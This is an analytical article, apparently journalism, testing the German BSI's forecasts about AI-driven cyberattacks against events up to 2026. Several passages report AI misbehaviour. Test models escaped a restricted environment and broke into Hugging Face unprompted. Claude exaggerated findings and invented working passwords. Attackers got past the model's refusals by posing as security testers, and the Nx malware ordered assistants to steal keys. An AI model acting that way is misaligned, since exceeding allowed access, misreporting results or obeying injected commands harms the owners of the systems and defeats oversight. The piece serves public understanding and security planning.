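Sceptics can cite the BSI's own reports as evidence that people who could not program were able to buy the means to attack long before they had chatbots. Chapter 2 of the 2023 report describes a criminal economy that sold services for every step of a complex attack, from access to a victim's network to help with negotiating the ransom. Suppliers specialised, improved their tools and passed them on to many customers, who paid them a commission. By 2024 the services included malware that switches off a victim's detection systems.

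After police took over the systems of the ransomware service LockBit in February 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency identified 194 affiliates, as its customers were called, and found that 114 of them had apparently never received a ransom. They already had working ransomware, so they must have struggled to get into networks, find valuable data or persuade victims to pay. A model that only writes malware would not have solved those problems. Other criminals succeeded through distribution rather than clever code. Badbox, the largest botnet in Germany in the BSI's 2025 report, spread through devices that were already infected when they left the factory.

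The argument is strong against the narrow claim that AI gave unskilled people malware they could not otherwise have had, but weaker against the broader claim that AI lowered entry barriers, which also include money and contacts. Someone who uses a chatbot instead of renting ransomware doesn't have to find a supplier, win its trust or hand over part of the profit, and doesn't risk losing the service if the police shut the supplier down. AI can also turn an unskilled person into a supplier, as the British case showed, and can help with the steps at which so many of LockBit's affiliates failed.

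In February 2026, Amazon's security team reported that a Russian-speaking individual or small group with limited technical skills had gained access to more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The attackers used commercial AI services to write tools and plan attacks. Amazon thought that an operation of this size would previously have required a larger and more skilled team. The attackers got in through weak passwords and exposed login pages, and they usually moved on to easier targets when a system was better protected.

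## Did AI begin to find vulnerabilities and run attacks by itself?

The attackers in Amazon's report got in through weak passwords, which a careful company can avoid. An AI system that found and exploited unknown software flaws by itself would threaten careful companies too. In April 2024 the BSI thought no such system would appear soon, and later events have tested this forecast more than any of its others.

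### What the BSI expected and what it thought unlikely

In 2023 the BSI wrote, without qualification, that language models can help search the internet for vulnerabilities in program code and company networks. It said they can also help find or write exploits, which are programs or scripts that use a flaw to take control of a system or crash it. Attackers would therefore need less knowledge of specialist tools. The BSI also thought models were likely to change how intruders spread through a network, collect data and widen their access rights, partly because intruders might find the company's own AI system there and use it against the company.

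In its April 2024 paper, the BSI said it knew of no AI that could discover and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities by itself, and of no tool that automated a whole attack, from choosing the target to breaking in, heise online reported. The BSI expected more such projects and tools but did not say when they would get beyond demonstrations.

The two versions of the forecast about autonomous agents differ in scope as well as in strength. In the paper, the BSI wrote of agents that can compromise "any infrastructure", but the word "any" is missing from the announcement reprinted by Silicon Saxony. An agent that broke into one badly protected company without help would therefore count against the forecast in the announcement but not the one in the paper. Unless the difference arose in translation, the BSI made a bolder claim to the public than its paper supported.

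### The assumption about progress

Plattner's assumption that there would be no significant breakthroughs in language models was the first to look doubtful. In September 2024, less than five months after the paper, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model. Such models work through many intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them by rewarding correct solutions, which suits programming and hacking exercises because a computer can check whether a solution works. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, which anyone could download and run without a provider monitoring its use.

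METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would take. The best models managed tasks of less than ten minutes in April 2024 and about an hour by March 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, puts public models at up to 27 hours and says this length doubles about every 3.6 months. The latest result comes from a new and harder set of tasks, so it is only roughly comparable with the earlier ones. The tasks are mostly software work rather than break-ins, but a break-in also takes many steps and requires an agent to notice and repair its own mistakes.

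Fairly steady progress made the tasks that models can manage more than a hundred times longer in two and a half years, so the lack of a breakthrough is no reason to expect agents to stay weak. The BSI could use the same numbers to defend the wording of its assumption, since no single point on the curve has to be called a breakthrough. But read that way, the assumption doesn't help predict what agents will be able to do.

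The agency no longer makes that assumption. According to osna.fm's *BSI Issues AI‑Agent Security Guidelines*, a BSI spokesperson told a news agency that AI systems would develop "continuously or even disruptively". The spokesperson said this when OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model operate its user's computer, was new.

### From known flaws to unknown ones

The BSI's description of the technology in April 2024 was accurate. That month, Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois published *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, in which they tested a GPT-4 agent on fifteen known flaws. The agent exploited 87 percent of them when given their public descriptions but only 7 percent without the descriptions, which showed that it could use flaws other people had found but could rarely find them itself.

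In November 2024, Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. SQLite's developers fixed it before it reached an official release. Google believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding such a flaw in widely used software. It was a single flaw, found by a well-funded research team, and no criminals are known to have had a similar tool at the time.

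In April 2026 Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every widely used operating system and web browser, according to dpa's *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026). One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its focus on security. Most of the vulnerabilities had no security update yet, so Anthropic could describe only a few publicly, and outsiders could not check the total. Anthropic did not release the model to the general public, but gave access to companies such as Apple, Amazon and Microsoft so that they could fix their software first.

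Independent researchers helped to build a test of the next step, turning a flaw into a working exploit. The Max Planck Society's *AI agents and cybersecurity* (2026) describes the test, ExploitGym, which contains 898 real vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120, and the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, exploited 15. Opus 4.6 had come out two months before Mythos. Mythos still failed on more than four out of five, and Thorsten Holz, who co-led the test's development, considers it an exaggeration to think that AI models can crack any system at will.

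In October 2026 the issue reached ordinary websites, an estimated 70 percent of which use the programming language PHP. On 21 October PHP's developers released emergency updates for two critical flaws, which security researchers had reported after auditing the code with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) says the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because many people feared that attackers with AI would be faster than the updates. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no mass exploitation.

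Defenders or researchers found the flaws in the cases of Mythos, Big Sleep and the PHP audits. These cases show what the technology can do, but give little evidence of how many flaws criminals have found with it. They do support advice from 2024. In the announcement of the April paper, Plattner called it crucial for open-source projects to use AI tools before malicious actors did. Researchers used them first on PHP, an open-source project, although the leak shortened the developers' head start.

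### How much of an attack has AI carried out?

In 2025, criminals began to use AI to carry out whole stages of an attack. That August, Anthropic reported that one person had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to extort them. The agent helped to break into networks and collect passwords, chose which data to take, and worked out how much money to demand. Ransom demands sometimes exceeded 500,000 dollars. The person still ran the operation, but with the agent did work that would normally have required a team.

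In November 2025, Anthropic described a more automated campaign that it had noticed in mid-September. It attributed the attacks with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers used Claude Code against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies around the world, and succeeded in a small number of cases. They pretended to work for a security company testing its clients' defences so that the model would not refuse to help.

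Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the campaign. It explored the targets' systems, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions per attack, such as whether to move from exploring a system to breaking into it. This fits the BSI's 2023 expectation that models would change how intruders spread and how they collect data. But these intruders brought their own model, whereas the BSI had imagined them taking over the victim's.

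Security researchers had doubts about the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British specialist, criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would have let other defenders recognise the attack and check the account. Anthropic named no victims and did not explain how it calculated the figure of 80 to 90 percent, which depends heavily on what counts as a unit of work. It also corrected its announcement, which had first said that the model made thousands of requests per second. The model had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Anthropic also sells AI for cyber defence, so it benefits if the threat looks serious.

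Anthropic's account is more believable because it includes its own product's failures. Claude exaggerated its findings, claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and presented public information as secret. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, since people had to check the results. The campaign went far beyond anything the BSI had found in April 2024, but it fell short of the full automation the agency had called unlikely.

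In 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network. The attack required 32 steps, from first exploration to full control. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms had no consequences, so the result applies best to small and badly protected organisations.

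In July 2026, an AI system broke into a real company without anyone having told it to. OpenAI was testing several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on ExploitGym in an environment with very restricted internet access. According to the Max Planck Society, the models obtained unrestricted access and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were apparently looking for information that would help with the test tasks, and wrongly treated Hugging Face as the place to find it.

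This case is the strongest evidence against the forecast as the announcement worded it, because people chose neither the target nor the time of the attack. In the espionage campaign, they had chosen both. However, no criminal was involved, and the models belonged to one of the best-equipped AI companies in the world.

Holz nevertheless doubts that individuals could now rob a bank at the push of a button. An attacker needs a target, a way in, knowledge of the network and a way to avoid detection, and a language model is only one part of that. Holz is more worried about professionals who build such models into automated attack systems and combine them with stolen passwords. Criminal use so far seems closer to this second scenario, since in both of Anthropic's cases from 2025 people supplied the plan and the model did most of the work.

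### Turning a victim's own AI against it

The BSI had said only that intruders might misuse an AI system they found inside a company. This happened on a large scale in August 2025, when attackers published manipulated versions of Nx, a tool that many programmers use to build software. The malware in these versions looked for AI assistants such as Claude Code, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q on victims' computers, and instructed the assistants to search for files containing passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It then posted what it had collected publicly on the victims' own accounts at GitHub, a platform for program code.

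The security company Wiz counted more than a thousand valid GitHub access keys among the stolen data. Some of the assistants refused to help, and the malware also collected keys by ordinary means, so it is unclear how much the attackers gained from the AI.

The case fits the BSI's reasoning better than it fits the target the agency had in mind, which was a central system with broad knowledge of the company. The attackers instead used small assistants on individual programmers' computers. Both kinds of system were attractive because of the access rights their owners had granted them. The attackers also didn't need to hide a prompt injection in a web page, because malware already running on the computer could send instructions to the assistant directly.

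### How the BSI changed its view

The BSI still judged the threat to be stable at a high level in the year to June 2025, which ended before the espionage campaign. In April 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, Plattner said that the BSI took the announcement very seriously and expected "upheavals" in how people deal with vulnerabilities. She also raised questions of national and European sovereignty. The BSI had not been able to test the model and knew how it worked only from conversations with the developers, so it was revising its assessment largely on the basis of what Anthropic said. A lobbying letter of May 2026 in the Bundestag's register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2606290046*, complained that Europe had no access to such models and no reliable picture of their abilities.

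By July the BSI had issued a security advisory on AI, which Silicon Saxony's *Dresden Institute for Data Protection* (2026) quotes at length. The agency's main concern was that researchers and attackers find more vulnerabilities and the time between discovery and exploitation is "shrinking dramatically or even turning negative", meaning that attacks begin before an update exists. It recommended the familiar measures of knowing which systems you run, installing updates quickly, recording network activity, and requiring a second proof of identity. The advice changed much less than the forecast, since Plattner had already asked organisations in 2024 to install updates faster and detect attacks earlier.

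In August a BSI spokesperson told the newspaper *Handelsblatt* that the leading developers' models could now exploit the flaws they found. Knauth (2026) also reports in *Behörden warnen vor mehr KI-gestützten Cyberangriffen* that high computing needs and costs were still keeping criminals from using the strongest models, although the BSI expected cheaper hardware to lower this hurdle.

The 2026 annual report, published on 19 November, covers July 2025 to June 2026, a period that includes the espionage campaign and Mythos but not the break-in at Hugging Face or the PHP flaws. The BSI describes agentic AI as a high-performance component of attackers' infrastructure, which finds vulnerabilities, develops exploits for them and links several flaws into new routes of attack. This helps attackers get into a network and spread inside it. Knauth's *Alltagsgeräte im Visier* (2026) reports that Plattner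 spoke of a "disruption" that had set new standards, and that criminals take an average of eight days to exploit a new flaw.

The figures the BSI gave to support its new rating are a poor measure of AI's role. It recorded 48 percent more attacks that exploit vulnerabilities and 57 percent more scans for openings. The scan figures come from a honeypot, a decoy system that records incoming requests but not whether an AI agent or an ordinary scanning program sent them, and attackers automated such scans long before language models existed. The agency's new Cyber Index, which combines exposure, attacks and damage and starts from 100 in 2024, averaged 170 points and peaked at 238 in the second quarter of 2026. Mythos appeared in that quarter, but the fastest-growing part of the index was exposure, which rose 117 percent, and both AI and insecure household devices contributed to that rise.

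In November 2026 the BSI wrote that advanced models scan for flaws "almost fully automatically", but it called AI a component and still did not say that AI attacks by itself.

### How long is the near future?

Whether the BSI's April 2024 forecast failed depends mostly on what "near future" meant, which the agency never defined. The case against the agency is that readers could reasonably have taken the phrase to mean two or three years, which is how far ahead a town hall or company might plan its security spending. An NCSC paper on the same subject had used "near-term" to mean two years just three months earlier. The largely automated espionage campaign came 17 months after the forecast, Mythos came just under two years after it, and the break-in at Hugging Face came 27 months after it, all within a three-year planning period. Anyone who had put off preparing because the BSI thought autonomous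 attacks highly unlikely would have had too little time.

The BSI's forecast can be defended if "near future" means about a year, until the next annual report or the one after. The BSI had presented its paper as a current assessment and promised to keep following the research. In April 2025 the best models could still manage tasks of only an hour or two, and nobody had documented an agent that attacked real organisations without human direction. On this reading the forecast was right for about a year, which is of some use in a field that changes this fast.

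The BSI's claim is also easier to defend because it used the word "available", since an agent can exist in a laboratory for some time before criminals can use it. Anthropic withheld Mythos, and in August 2026 the BSI still thought that most criminals could not afford the strongest models.

The shorter reading is fair to the BSI, given what it could know, but the longer one is closer to how its audience would have used the forecast. On the longer reading, the announcement did poorly, since the BSI had said that agents that compromise IT systems completely independently were highly unlikely, and OpenAI's models did so in July 2026. The sentence in the paper still holds, because no known agent can break into whatever infrastructure it targets, but it would also hold if an AI could break into half the companies in Germany.
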